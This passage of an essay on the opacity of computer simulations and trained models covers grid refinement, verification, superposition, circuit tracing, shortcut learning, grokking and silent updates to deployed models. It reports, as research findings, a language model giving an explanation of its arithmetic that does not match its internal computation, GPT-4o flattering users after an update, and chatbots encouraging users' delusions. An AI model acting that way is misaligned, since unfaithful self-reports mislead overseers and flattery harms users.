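None of these difficulties is unique to simulation. The four-colour proof has too many steps to check but is not a simulation, Richardson put the weather on a grid by hand, and Henri Poincaré described sensitivity to starting conditions before the First World War. Kaminski, Resch and Küster's claim is more defensible if it concerns scientific method as a whole. Scientists who simulate the climate routinely face all of these difficulties at once in getting from their equations to their results.

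### Refining the grid

A modeler can estimate the discretization error without following the steps of the computation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that the most important indirect check is probably to make the grid finer and see whether the results converge, and how fast.

Suppose a program computes the peak height of a flood. With cells 400 metres wide it gives 10.8 metres, with 200-metre cells it gives 10.2, and with 100-metre cells it gives 10.05. The test assumes that the result *f* depends on the cell width *h* in a simple way:

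$$f(h) \approx F + C\,h^{p}$$

*F* is the result on an infinitely fine grid, *C* is a constant, and *p* is the order of the method, which says how quickly the error falls. Halving *h* divides the error by 2ᵖ, and so it also divides the change from one run to the next by 2ᵖ:

$$2^{p} = \frac{10.8-10.2}{10.2-10.05} = \frac{0.6}{0.15} = 4, \qquad p = 2$$

The observed order is 2. The remaining error then follows from the last change:

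$$F \approx 10.05 - \frac{0.15}{2^{2}-1} = 10.0$$

So the three runs were too high by 0.8, 0.2 and 0.05 metres. The estimate used none of the program's intermediate steps.

The coffee program shows that this works on a problem with a known answer. Steps of 1, 0.5 and 0.25 minutes give 44.41, 45.09 and 45.43 degrees. The second change is about half the first, as expected, because stepping forward in this way is a method of order 1. Extrapolating with that order gives 45.76 degrees, and the exact formula gives 45.75.

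However, the flood formula has three unknowns, *F*, *C* and *p*, so three results will nearly always fit it if they get closer together as the cells shrink. An observed order of 2 is good evidence only if the programmers used a method that should have order 2. A fourth run with 50-metre cells would test the formula, which predicts a result of 10.0125. But in a three-dimensional model, halving the time step and the cell size in every direction makes a run take about 16 times as much computation.

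The test also assumes that the cells are already small enough for one error term to dominate, that the solution has no sudden jumps, that only the grid changes between runs, and that rounding errors are much smaller than the differences between the results. When these assumptions fail, the failure is sometimes visible in the results. Results of 10.8, 10.2 and 9.6 would give a ratio of 1, which shows no sign of convergence. Results of 10.8, 10.2 and 10.5 would give a negative ratio, for which the formula gives no order.

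Modellers of the ocean and atmosphere often can't keep everything else the same when they refine a grid. One group simulated currents in the Labrador Sea with grid spacings of 4/3, 1/3 and 1/12 of a degree. Eddies too small for the coarse grid dominated the results on the fine one, so refinement added physical processes as well as reducing an error. A cloud scheme tuned for cells 300 kilometres wide may be wrong for cells 30 kilometres wide. In a chaotic model, a forecast for a distant date won't converge on any practical grid, although averages might.

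A program can also converge neatly to the solution of the wrong equation. If the coffee programmer had typed 25 instead of 20 for the room temperature, refinement would have raised no alarm. The method of manufactured solutions, which Jebeile and Ardourel describe, would catch this. The tester makes up a solution, such as *T* = 50 + 10 sin *t*, and works out what heating the cup would need for that solution to be exact:

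$$\frac{dT}{dt} = -0.1\,(T-20) + \left(3 + \sin t + 10\cos t\right)$$

She adds the term in the large brackets to the program and checks whether the output approaches the made-up curve as the steps get shorter. No real cup of coffee would follow this curve, but she is testing only whether the program correctly solves the equation she meant to write.

### How much numerical error is tolerable

Fillion and Corless (2014), in *On the epistemological analysis of modeling and computational error*, measure computational error in a way that scientists can interpret as modelling error. Their principle, as Formánek quotes it, is that if the errors from discretization and rounding are small compared with the errors in the model and the measurements, then "for all we know, our approximate numerical answer can be the right one". For example, a computational error of five centimetres in a flood height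 may not matter if the errors in the model and the measurements are much larger.

One way to compare the error from the time steps with the uncertainty in *k* is to find a slightly different problem that the program solves exactly. With *k* = 0.1 and one-minute steps, the coffee program multiplies the temperature gap by 0.9 every minute. The exact formula does the same when *k* = 0.1054, so the program's answer is exactly right for a cup that cools about 5 per cent faster. If the programmer measured *k* only to within 10 per cent, her own cup might well be that one, and shorter steps would gain her little. If she knows *k* to within 1 per cent, she should use steps of a tenth of a minute, which give the exact answer for *k* = 0.1005.

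This way of thinking also helps with chaotic systems, where a computed path can be far from the exact solution of the original equations and still exactly solve those equations with small disturbances added. If the real system is subject to disturbances at least as large, the path is one the system might have taken, but it can't be used to predict what the system will do.

The principle establishes only that the answer *can* be right. A model can satisfy it and still badly misrepresent how things work. Formánek's example is epicycles, the circles on circles of ancient astronomy, which matched the observed positions of the planets to within observational error. Applying the principle also requires separate estimates of the errors it compares.

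### Errors that hide one another

If a gauge on the river in the flood example had recorded a peak of 10.8 metres, the coarsest run would match it exactly. But the equations imply a peak of 10.0 metres, so the model must be 0.8 metres too low, and the error from the coarse grid happens to make up the difference. A modeller who had only the coarse run would think her model was excellent, yet refining the grid would make the fit worse.

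The refinement test separated the two errors here, but Winsberg argues that scientists with complex models can rarely separate them. When a model is complex and nonlinear enough, he says, they can seldom give a strong mathematical argument that the output is close to the true solution of the equations. Instead they try to show that the model and the method of computation together give good enough results. They compare the output with known solutions, with other simulations and above all with data. In Winsberg's words, quoted by Jebeile and Ardourel, the results "are sanctioned all at once", which makes verification and validation parts of a single effort.

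He also questions whether there is a fixed set of equations to verify against. Modellers often choose equations as a compromise between what best describes the phenomenon and what a computer can handle, and sometimes partly to cancel discretization errors. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the Arakawa operator as an example. The entry concludes that Frigg and Reiss were wrong to treat the accuracy of the solution as purely mathematical, since whether a solution is close enough to be useful is a practical matter.

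Margaret Morrison replied in 2015 that Winsberg overstates how entangled verification and validation are. She argues that verification is a structured procedure with its own techniques, such as manufactured solutions, and that engineers carry it out before validation for good reason. Lenhard counters that a program can't run until its parameters have values, and modellers tune those values to fit the data, so some validation comes before verification. Jebeile and Ardourel answer that once the values are fixed, modellers can go back and verify the program independently. This seems right, but it requires that they can still estimate the tuned model's numerical error, which Winsberg doubts.

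Jebeile and Ardourel put their hopes in formal methods, such as the proofs behind the CompCert compiler, because these need no data. Their main example is ADCIRC, a storm surge model that the US Army Corps of Engineers uses. John Baugh and Alper Altuntas used a tool called Alloy to check rules about the mesh of triangles that represents sea and shore, for instance that no two parts are joined only at a single corner. The check took less than a minute on a laptop. However, Alloy examined only cases within a size limit that the user sets, and the real mesh has more than 1.2 million triangles. A well-formed mesh also doesn't show how far the computed water level is from the true solution. In a 2017 survey of modellers, about 21 per cent used formal methods for verification and 36 per cent used systematic trial and error.

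Verification and validation can be separated in some fields but not in others, so Winsberg's description of them as entangled fits a wide range of models but not all. Whether they can be separated probably depends less on formal methods than on whether scientists can refine the grid without changing what the model represents. Someone computing the stress in a steel beam usually can, but a climate modeller usually can't, because the cloud scheme depends on the size of the grid cells.

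Formánek thinks the problem is quite general, because computer methods mix the errors of the target, the model and the numerics. For example, long waves in deep water travel faster than short ones, so a group of waves spreads out as it moves. A simulation's grid also makes waves of different lengths travel at different speeds, even when the equations give them all the same speed. A modeller who sees a simulated group spread out can't tell just by looking how much of the spreading comes from the water. The same uncertainty affects beliefs about nature. Meteorologists have long held that tiny disturbances limit how far ahead anyone can forecast the weather, and their simulations show the same thing. But Formánek reports that some now wonder whether this is a fact about the atmosphere, because learned weather models do not show the effect.

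He suggests separating the errors by proving that the method is stable, proving whether the equations are sensitive, establishing the property in the target without a computer, or comparing the results with experiments. For a projection of the climate in 2100, the last two are unavailable for now and the proofs are out of reach. Modellers must therefore rely on the combined evidence that Winsberg describes. This evidence can support a model well for conditions like those of the past century, but errors that cancel in today's climate may not cancel in a warmer one.

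## Size and learned representations in trained models

Scale opacity comes from a trained model's size and from internal representations that nobody designed. The model's makers can inspect its training program, data and weights without finding out why it gives the answers it does. A climate modeller who can't say how far her results are from the exact solution still knows which equations she meant to solve, but the makers of a trained model have no such equations.

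### Two classifiers with nothing hidden

In the best-known account of the problem, Burrell argued that a learning program's code can be short and clear, and its data easy to understand even in large amounts. The difficulty arises when the two interact. The finished model's logic depends on so many examples and variables at once that nobody can work it out from either the code or the data. An expert with full access may therefore understand the model little better than an outsider. Burrell supported this account by examining two small classifiers.

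One of Burrell's examples is a neural network that recognizes handwritten digits. It has a single hidden layer, a row of units between the pixels of the image and the ten possible answers. With 400 pixels and 25 hidden units, such a network has about 10,000 weights. Each hidden unit has one weight for every pixel, so Burrell could display a unit's weights as a small picture of the areas to which it responds. These pictures show only blotches, whereas a person dividing up the task would probably start with parts such as a horizontal bar, a closed oval or a diagonal line. The network still tells the digits apart, but Burrell could not say what any one unit contributes, or why a particular scrawl is classified as a 7 and not a 1.

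Burrell's other example is a spam filter that has learned one weight for each word on a list. It adds up the weights of the words in an email and marks the email as spam if the total is high enough. Burrell could read these weights, and some of the largest were for ordinary words such as "our", "click" and "visit". People recognize spam by its genre, such as the story of a stranger who offers a share of a fortune, but the filter can't represent a story because it ignores the order of words.

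Burrell's two examples do not support her claim equally well. Anyone with the filter's weights can list the words that contributed most to a classification and say which deletions would have let the message through. By Beisbart's standard, someone who can do this understands a good deal, even if a person would give a different sort of reason. The digit network is more opaque because its parts have no obvious meaning, but it is tiny. So although Burrell emphasizes scale, neither example is opaque mainly because of its size.

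Duede and Davey (2024), in *Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity*, compare a trained network with the program behind the four-colour proof. Appel and Haken could say at any moment which arrangement their program was checking and how, although nobody could check the whole run by hand. If someone trained a network to do the same job, and it had never made a mistake, its makers could still say which arrangement it was checking, but not how. Duede and Davey locate the opacity in the finished network. The training procedure is clear enough that students write their own versions in a first course.

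### Size without strangeness

Mann and colleagues treat complexity and "foreign representation" as separate sources of opacity. A system is complex if it has many elements or if they interact in complicated ways. Its representations are foreign if it stores information in a form, or with content, that people don't use.

Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, asks which properties of neural networks are enough to cause opacity on their own. He calls a network inference-opaque if experts who inspect it can't say why, in general, it gives a certain output for a certain input. To test a property of neural networks, he adds it to a simple model that people regard as transparent and checks whether the model becomes opaque. He uses small decision trees, which are nested if-then questions, and small Naive Bayes classifiers, which treat each word of a text as a separate piece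 of evidence with its own probability.

| Property | Søgaard's test case | Enough for inference-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | A decision tree or Naive Bayes classifier with millions of parameters | Yes |
| Continuous values | A small Naive Bayes classifier, which already uses probabilities | No |
| Nonlinear steps | A small decision tree, which is already nonlinear | No |
| Parameters with no assigned meaning | A small decision tree that asks about a compound quantity, such as mass | No |
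| Training on small batches of data | A trained network and an identical one that arose by chance from random weights | No |

Søgaard illustrates the effect of size with film reviews. For a short review, one can say that four positive words outweighed two negative ones. As reviews get longer, the number of relevant words eventually exceeds what anyone can keep in mind. Two identical networks are equally easy or hard to understand, whatever their histories, although training on small batches makes it hard to say how the weights arose. Søgaard ends with the bold hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque. If so, most attempts to simplify networks don't go nearly far enough. Some methods can remove 95% of the weights with little loss of accuracy, but a network with a million weights would still have 50,000 left.

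Size is clearly enough to make a model opaque, but large models can be opaque in different ways. Nobody can take in a Naive Bayes classifier with a million words all at once, but anyone can look up a word and see which class it counts toward. In a large neural network, looking up a single weight usually doesn't help. The philosopher John Zerilli calls a model fathomable if a person can contemplate it all at once and intelligible if she can inspect it piece by piece. He ties intelligibility to linearity. Søgaard rightly objects that a small decision tree is nonlinear but easy to inspect, though Zerilli's distinction is still useful without the tie to linearity.

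Søgaard also seems to dismiss parameters with no assigned meaning too easily. Mass, which he describes as density times volume, is a compound quantity that physicists named long ago, whereas a weighted mixture of forty pixels has no name. He would reply that people can make sense of any mixture with few enough parts, which is probably true for very small networks.

### Three concepts in two neurons

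Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, give an example that needs only six numbers. Suppose a network has two neurons and has to represent three concepts: red, green and blue. There aren't enough neurons for each concept to have its own, but each can have its own direction in the plane:

$$\text{red} = (1,\,0), \qquad \text{green} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right), \qquad \text{blue} = \left(-\tfrac{1}{2},\,-\tfrac{\sqrt3}{2}\right)$$

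In each pair, the left-hand number is the activity of neuron A and the right-hand number is that of neuron B. Neuron A is 1 for red and −1/2 for both green and blue, so someone who records only neuron A can't tell green from blue. Neuron B is 0 for red, about 0.87 for green and about −0.87 for blue, but an activity of 0 could mean either red or no colour. Neither neuron stands for one concept, so this is a small example of distributed representation, in which patterns of activity across neurons represent concepts.

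The concepts can still be recovered by taking the dot product of the activity with each colour's direction and replacing negative results with zero. Pure red gives 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which becomes 1, 0 and 0. Red and green together give neuron activities of 1/2 and 0.87, and the dot products are 1/2, 1/2 and −1, so red and green are recovered at half strength and blue is absent. If all three colours are present at full strength, they cancel out and none can be recovered. Different colours can also collide, as when a dark red at one-third strength produces exactly the same activity as a salmon pink with full red and two-thirds each of green and blue. Collisions do not occur if no more than two of the colours are ever present together.

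Researchers call it superposition when a network stores more concepts than it has neurons. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) describes very small networks trained to compress five artificial features into two dimensions. When many features occurred together, the networks kept the two most important and dropped the rest, but when each feature was rare, they represented all five as directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon. Training produced this arrangement, which nobody had designed, because it reduced the error.

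*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) reports that neurons in large language models rarely correspond to a single clean feature, and that one neuron may respond to city names, date formats, pieces of programming code and proper names, depending on the context.

Larger networks have room for far more concepts. If *n* directions share *d* neurons, at least one pair must overlap by

$$\sqrt{\frac{n-d}{d\,(n-1)}}$$

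or more, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means pointing along the same line. For three colours and two neurons, this is 1/2. For 10,000 concepts and 1,000 neurons it is only 0.03, so the interference between any two concepts could be slight. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that for concepts that are simply present or absent, and for suitably arranged directions, the procedure identifies exactly which ones are present as long as their number is at most of the order of √*d*. If the concepts occur at random, the procedure nearly always copes with more, up to the order of *d*/log *n*.

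A person who knows the directions that represent concepts in a network can decode those concepts with simple arithmetic, even when they are in superposition. But a trained network doesn't come with a list of these directions, so researchers have to find them.

The colours are also an easy case because everyone already has the concepts. Mann and colleagues note that a network may instead respond to patterns that mean nothing to people. Their evidence is adversarial examples, which are inputs altered too subtly for people to notice, but enough to make a network give a wrong answer. In 2019, Andrew Ilyas and colleagues reported an experiment suggesting that such patterns can be informative. They altered pictures so that a network would, for example, take a dog for a cat, and labelled each picture with the network's mistaken answer. Then they trained a new network on these pictures alone. Nearly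 all the labels looked wrong to a person, yet the new network classified ordinary pictures far better than chance, so it must have learned something about real cats from patterns that people can't see.

### What a network has learned

The philosopher Florian Boge distinguished in 2022 between how a network learns and what it has learned. People may not know how training changed the network in response to the data, or they may not know which features of the data its success depends on. Boge thinks that ignorance of how a network learns is much like the opacity of simulations, because both come from complicated algorithms. He thinks that ignorance of what it has learned has no counterpart in simulation, because people who build a simulation start from an idea of the thing they want to represent, while those who train a network need only an idea of the data.

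Boge argues that the two are independent because researchers can reduce one without affecting the other. In one of his examples, from particle physics, Spencer Chang and colleagues trained networks in 2018 to detect a hypothetical new particle in simulated data. To find out whether the networks depended on the particle's mass, they reweighted the data so that mass carried no information, and measured how much performance fell. For one version of the particle, the networks could then do no better than guess. For another version, whose decay products flew off at angles that also helped identify it, the networks kept some of their ability until the physicists removed the information about angles as well. The physicists found out what the networks had learned without examining the weights or following the training.

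But they already knew which quantities to remove. If a network picked out traces of an unexpected particle, it might depend on a feature that physics has no concept for yet. Boge sees this as the main danger for science, since researchers could make a discovery they can't understand.

In his later work, Humphreys expressed a similar worry, which he called representational opacity. According to Ratti's *Epistemic Control and the Normativity of Machine Learning-Based Science* (2026), Humphreys describes a network's representations as implicit and distributed. They are implicit because people need some inference or transformation to work out what they refer to, and often nobody knows which one is needed. They are distributed in the way the colours are. Representations in traditional scientific models are mostly local by comparison. In the coffee program, for example, *k* stands only for how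 fast one cup loses heat. Humphreys feared that science would come to depend on machine representations of the world that people cannot translate into their own terms.

Ratti restates this as a loss of epistemic control, which comes in degrees and has two conditions, tracking and tracing. Tracking means scientists can establish whether a method conforms to the standards of their field, and tracing means someone can follow how it reached its result. Ratti thinks Humphreys exaggerates the loss. Cancer biologists can't turn a large trained model into an explanation of how a tumour develops, because such an explanation has to show how a manageable number of parts work together. But if they only want to sort tumours into types, they can compare the model's types with clinical and laboratory measurements. People also keep control of much of the process, since they choose the data, the measure of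 success and the balance between missed tumours and false alarms.

The point about goals is sound. The argument from human choices is less convincing, because a team can choose its data carefully and still not know that the data contain a misleading cue. Ratti counts such "shortcuts" among the failures of tracking. The measurements used for comparison would expose a shortcut only if they came from cases where the shortcut no longer worked. Ratti also concedes that the tools affect the goals, because biologists who use models that predict well but explain little will tend to prioritize prediction.

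### Tracing steps inside a language model

Interpretability researchers try to find the directions that a network uses and work out how they affect one another. In March 2025, Anthropic published two studies on a method called circuit tracing. The researchers trained replacement components to imitate part of a model. For Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, these components contained 30 million features. Few were active at any one time, and many responded to something a person could name, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers calculated how strongly each active feature affected later features and the answer. They then discarded the weak links, grouped similar features by hand and drew the result as a graph.

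In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it answered Austin. The graph contained features for Texas between those for Dallas and Austin, which suggested that the model had worked out the state as an intermediate step. To check this, the researchers replaced the activity for Texas in the original model with activity for California, and the model answered Sacramento.

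Another graph showed how the model added 36 and 59. One group of features estimated the sum while another computed its last digit. When asked how it had done the addition, the model described carrying the one, the method taught in school. Its explanation therefore did not match the computation shown in the graph.

The researchers said their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose the prompts and judged the results themselves, so this doesn't mean they understood a quarter of what the model does. Even a successful graph covered only a fraction of the computation, and a prompt of a few dozen words could take hours of work.

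In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew, Lindsey and colleagues (2026) looked for concepts that a model is ready to put into words, whether or not it does so. They used the Jacobian lens, named after the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. *Do Language Models Have a Global Workspace?* (2026) explains that the lens measures the average causal effect of an internal activation on the model's eventual outputs across many contexts. The researchers call the set of representations it identifies the J-space.

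Anthropic reports that these patterns play a causal part in some tasks. For example, once "France" is active in the J-space, Claude can use it to recall the country's capital, currency or continent. When the J-space was blocked, Claude could still hold an ordinary conversation but lost its "higher-order cognitive functions". This is good evidence that the lens finds something the model uses. But fluent speech, correct grammar and the recall of simple facts mostly don't involve the J-space, so much of the model's processing happens outside it. Because the lens identifies concepts by their effect on words, it also seems unlikely to find the wordless representations that worried Humphreys.

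Outsiders have begun to examine this work. In *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?*, Dehaene and Naccache (2026) comment on it as neuroscientists who helped develop the theory of consciousness that inspired it. They exchanged several rounds of questions with one of the researchers, and the report changed partly in response. Their scrutiny was useful but wasn't an independent replication. *J-Space*, an article on the Hugging Face website, reproduces a small example on an open model.

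### Partial and unfaithful accounts

Critics doubt that such accounts are complete, and sometimes that they are true. Søgaard compares explaining a network to summarizing *The Lord of the Rings* in one page, which leaves out most of the book. A half-page summary leaves out even more. Likewise, an account that is short enough to understand tends to be less faithful to the network.

In circuit tracing, the replacement components may reach the same answer as the original model by a different route, and often they reach a different answer. In tests on a smaller model, they predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. The researchers added correction terms on each prompt to remove the difference, but could not interpret those terms. They also took as given which earlier words the model attended to, so the graphs don't explain why it attended to them. Interventions are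 a partial safeguard because they act on the original model. But an intervention can push a model into a state that it would never reach by itself, and a successful one doesn't rule out other routes to the same answer.

Two experiments from 2025 show how easily an account of a network can look convincing. Thomas Heap and colleagues applied sparse autoencoders, a related tool for finding features, to language models with random weights. The features scored about as high on an automated interpretability rating as those from trained models, even though the random models had learned nothing. Maxime Méloux and colleagues studied tiny networks that compute whether exactly one of two inputs is on. They found many circuits within a network that each reproduced its behaviour, and many ways to interpret a single circuit.

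A model may have no single correct list of features. When Anthropic researchers studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku tracks its position in a line of text, they could describe the representation either as a family of separate features or as a single curve.

These findings count most against accounts that rely on the features looking sensible or on a circuit giving the right output. They matter less for the Dallas example, where the researchers changed an intermediate step and got the answer they expected. Someone who can make such a prediction understands a little more about why the model answered as it did. But researchers can make these predictions for only a minority of prompts, and Claude 3.5 Haiku is much less capable than the models Anthropic has released since.

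### A network that recognized the hospital

In 2018 John Zech and colleagues trained a network to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health. It had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two places, but only 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana University.

The team also found that a network could identify an X-ray's hospital system with more than 99.9 per cent accuracy. One clue was the metal token that radiographers place in the corner of the image to mark left or right. The token has nothing to do with the lungs, but it predicted pneumonia well in these data. About 34 per cent of the Mount Sinai X-rays showed pneumonia, compared with about 1 per cent of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking every Mount Sinai X-ray as more likely to show pneumonia than every NIH X-ray, without looking at any lungs,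 would have given an AUC of 0.861.

The test on new X-rays from the same two places could not reveal that the network was recognizing the hospital, because those X-rays contained the same clue. A network could score 0.931 by examining lungs well, or by examining them moderately well and also recognizing the hospital. The lower score in Indiana indicated a problem but not its cause, which might have been different patients or equipment.

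Zech and colleagues then varied how much the pneumonia rate differed between the two sources in the training data. When the difference was large, the network scored better on X-rays from those sources but no better on X-rays from Indiana, as one would expect if it had learned to use the hospital as evidence. Like the physicists who removed information about mass, they had to suspect a particular cue before they could test for it.

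Epic's sepsis model used orders for antibiotics as a cue, which was doubtful, but this was a named input that a doctor could question. The X-ray network's inputs are pixels, and no single pixel would have made a doctor suspicious.

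## How learning and constant updating add opacity

Learning opacity is a lack of understanding of how a model's weights develop during training. Someone who knew what every weight in a finished network did might still not know why training had produced those weights. Boge and Søgaard both distinguish learning opacity from ignorance of what a network has learned, and Stein and Raidl (2026) argue in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* that it has its own causes.

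The people who train a network lack this understanding too, so secrecy can't be the cause. Unlike climate scientists studying the atmosphere, they have a complete description of the process: the learning algorithm, its settings, the data and the source code. Yet they often can't predict, even roughly, how training will go until they have run it. Stein and Raidl argue that this is because training is a complex dynamical system, like a population of predators and prey, in which many parts keep changing one another and nothing controls the whole.

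### Gradient descent with two weights

Most networks, including the coffee network, learn by gradient descent. A loss function measures how wrong the network's output is, and the gradient lists how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. Each training step subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights:

$$w_i^{(n+1)} = w_i^{(n)} - \epsilon\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w_i}\big(w^{(n)}, x, y\big)$$

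Here $w_i^{(n)}$ is weight *i* after *n* steps, ε is the step size, *x* is a training input and *y* is the correct answer. The derivative depends on all the current weights, not just on weight *i*.

Take a network with only two weights, whose output is *w*₁·*w*₂·*x* and whose correct answer is *x* itself. For an input of 1, the loss is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)²/2, and each step changes the weights as follows:

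$$w_1 \leftarrow w_1 + \epsilon\,(1 - w_1w_2)\,w_2, \qquad w_2 \leftarrow w_2 + \epsilon\,(1 - w_1w_2)\,w_1$$

Suppose both weights start at 0.1 and the step size is 0.1. Their product is 0.01, so the error is 0.99, and each weight rises by 0.1 × 0.99 × 0.1 = 0.0099, to 0.1099. The product is 0.06 after ten steps, 0.33 after twenty and 0.97 after forty, as the weights approach (1, 1). If both weights start at −0.1, they approach (−1, −1) instead. The two finished networks have different weights but compute the same function, because the product is 1 in both cases.

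### Feedback and sensitivity

Stein and Raidl trace learning opacity to feedback between weights and gradients, sensitivity to the initial weights, and sensitivity to the training data.

Even a network with two weights shows feedback. Learning is slow at the start, when the error is largest, because each weight's step is multiplied by the other weight, which is still small. As one weight grows, the other changes faster. In a real network, each step can depend on millions of other weights. Stein and Raidl suggest that this may be why theorists have no manageable formula for how the weights of a realistic network change over time. Researchers therefore train networks and generalize from the results, an approach with the usual weaknesses of statistical work. Stein and Raidl cite a 2024 paper by Moritz Herrmann and colleagues, who complain of experiments biased towards the result the researchers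 wanted and of findings nobody could reproduce.

The two-weight network can also be very sensitive to its starting weights. From (0.1001, −0.1) it ends near (1, 1), but from (0.0999, −0.1) it ends near (−1, −1), much as a ball on the ridge of a roof can roll down either side. Stein and Raidl's evidence instead concerns the strategy for choosing initial weights, meaning the probability distribution from which a program draws them. In 2010 Xavier Glorot and Yoshua Bengio compared two distributions that differed only in their width, and for one type of network the test error differed by up to 12 percentage points. In 2015 Kaiming He and colleagues found that a network learned with one distribution and failed to learn at all with another. These results show that the choice of distribution matters a great deal, but not that tiny differences in the starting weights grow, as tiny differences do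 in the Lorenz equations. Stein and Raidl acknowledge that their case depends on what counts as a small change.

Both the content and the order of training data affect what a model learns. In 2009 Bengio and colleagues trained a network to recognize shapes, starting with regular ones such as squares and circles, then adding varied rectangles and ellipses. Its accuracy on new shapes depended on when they made the switch. In 2017 Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang altered a single training image too slightly for anyone to see, and the retrained model changed its answer on 16 of 30 test images. Stein and Raidl take this to show that even experts can't anticipate what the data will do. But Koh and Liang retrained only the network's last layer, which amounts to a logistic regression, and they found the alteration by calculating its effect beforehand.

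The most important difficulty is that in a large network, many settings of the weights fit the training data equally well but give different answers to new inputs. The two-weight network doesn't have this difficulty. It has only one training example, so the order of examples can't vary, and any two weights whose product is 1 give the right answer for every input.

### Grokking

In 2022 Alethea Power and colleagues were surprised by how small networks learned modular arithmetic, in which numbers start again from zero after reaching a limit, like the hours on a clock. One network was almost perfect on its training examples within 1,000 steps, but needed nearly a million steps to do as well on examples it had not seen. Anyone who had stopped training at 10,000 steps would have concluded that the network could only memorize. Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

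Neel Nanda and colleagues reverse-engineered a network of this kind in 2023. It had learned to add numbers modulo 113 by converting each number into angles and combining the angles with trigonometric identities. They then measured the strength of this mechanism throughout training and found that it grew steadily while accuracy on new examples was still poor. Accuracy rose sharply only once weight decay, a rule that shrinks all the weights slightly at every step, had removed the memorized answers.

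A score can improve suddenly without a sudden change in the network. *From Approximation to Emergence* warns that a score with a threshold can create an apparent jump. For example, if a model's errors are independent and its accuracy on single digits rises from 80 to 98 per cent, its accuracy on ten-digit answers will rise from 11 to 82 per cent.

Weight decay can't be the whole explanation, since later researchers produced grokking without it. *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons* (2026) reviews several rival accounts and reports that nobody has unified them. In one, the network at first barely changes the features it uses and only later learns better ones. Researchers have made progress on the length of the delay, though. According to *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking* (2026), amplifying the slowly varying part of the gradient can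 make grokking happen more than 50 times sooner. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (2026) works out how the initial weights, the strength of the pattern, regularization (penalties such as weight decay) and the amount of data together determine whether and when grokking occurs in a simplified setting.

Stein and Raidl borrow the notion of "pragmatic understanding" from Lenhard. A scientist has it if she can foresee the typical consequences of her assumptions without exact calculation and can control the phenomenon. By that standard, researchers now understand grokking fairly well in small networks that do arithmetic. They know much less about whether something similar happens to particular skills in a large language model, where nobody knows the exact rule the network is supposed to find.

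### Models with equal scores

Developers usually choose between models by testing them on data like the training data. In 2020 Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google showed that such tests can miss differences between models. They trained the same networks repeatedly, changing only the random seed, the number that determines the program's random choices. Their models for detecting eye disease scored similarly on the usual test but differently on images from a type of camera absent from the training data. They called the problem underspecification, because the training task does not determine which of many equally good models a developer will get.

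Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and Parthasarathy (2026) show the same thing in *Fairness Beyond a Single Run*. They adapted a speech recognition model six times on 460 hours of recordings. The six versions' error rates differed by at most 0.04 percentage points on a standard test with similar recordings, but by up to 8.57 points on Common Voice, a more varied collection. The version that did best on the standard test did worst on Common Voice. On another dataset, the error rate for Black speakers varied by 4.68 points between versions, while the margin of error that researchers normally report for a single version was 1.76 points wide.

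All six versions started from identical weights, so the seed affected only the order of the data and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training. Most of the variation remained when the team turned dropout off, which suggests that the order of the data caused it, although small hardware differences may have contributed. Adapting the model on 960 more varied hours reduced the variation but did not remove it.

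A high test score therefore doesn't carry over to another model trained with the same recipe, and it may be weak evidence of performance under conditions the test left out. Developers can train several versions and test each under the conditions of use, but this gets expensive. Ginjala and colleagues estimate that, for one of their measures of differences between accents, reliably detecting a moderate difference would take 94 training runs per design, which they describe as "more than anyone will train".

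### Changes after release

Even a careful test applies only to the version tested. A hospital may retrain a model on its recent patients, and a chatbot's developer may use customers' ratings as training data. After OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, in April 2025, the model flattered users so excessively that the company withdrew the update within days. OpenAI later explained that it had added a training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that its pre-release test results had generally looked good. The company knew what it had changed but did not foresee the effect. Users may not have known that anything had changed, which is a matter of secrecy and disclosure.

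Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues measured one such change in *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). In October 2025 they held 20-turn conversations with a GPT-5 model through OpenAI's programming interface, with another language model playing a user drawn to delusions or conspiracy theories. They compared these with conversations that an earlier project had run in August from the same 14 opening messages. In August, bad behaviour, such as encouraging delusions, was about ten times as common as good behaviour, such as suggesting that the user seek help. By October the ratio had reversed.

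A language model did the grading for that comparison. Human graders rated only the October conversations and found about two and a half times as much good behaviour as bad. But GPT-4o behaved much the same in both months, so the change is unlikely to come from the way the researchers ran the test. OpenAI says the name gpt-5-chat-latest points to whichever version ChatGPT currently uses, so the model behind the name can change. A researcher who cites the August result under that name is describing a system that users could no longer reach in October.

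Model names that include a date should be safer, but outsiders can't be sure that the model behind such a name stays the same. *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (2026) reports opposite results from one dated version of GPT-4o in May and June 2026, and infers that OpenAI silently updated it. That is possible, but all eight June runs gave a value of exactly zero, which could also come from a fault in the experiment.

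Continuous monitoring gives better evidence. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, sent the letter "x" to 189 online model services every hour and recorded the probabilities each assigned to its next token. Over more than four months they found 37 suspected changes, none of them among the 19 services OpenAI ran. Almost all the changes affected models with published weights, which other companies were hosting. The method can't distinguish a new model from new hardware or software, but either can matter to users. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that faults in Anthropic's infrastructure degraded up to 16 per cent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 in 2025 and went undetected for weeks.

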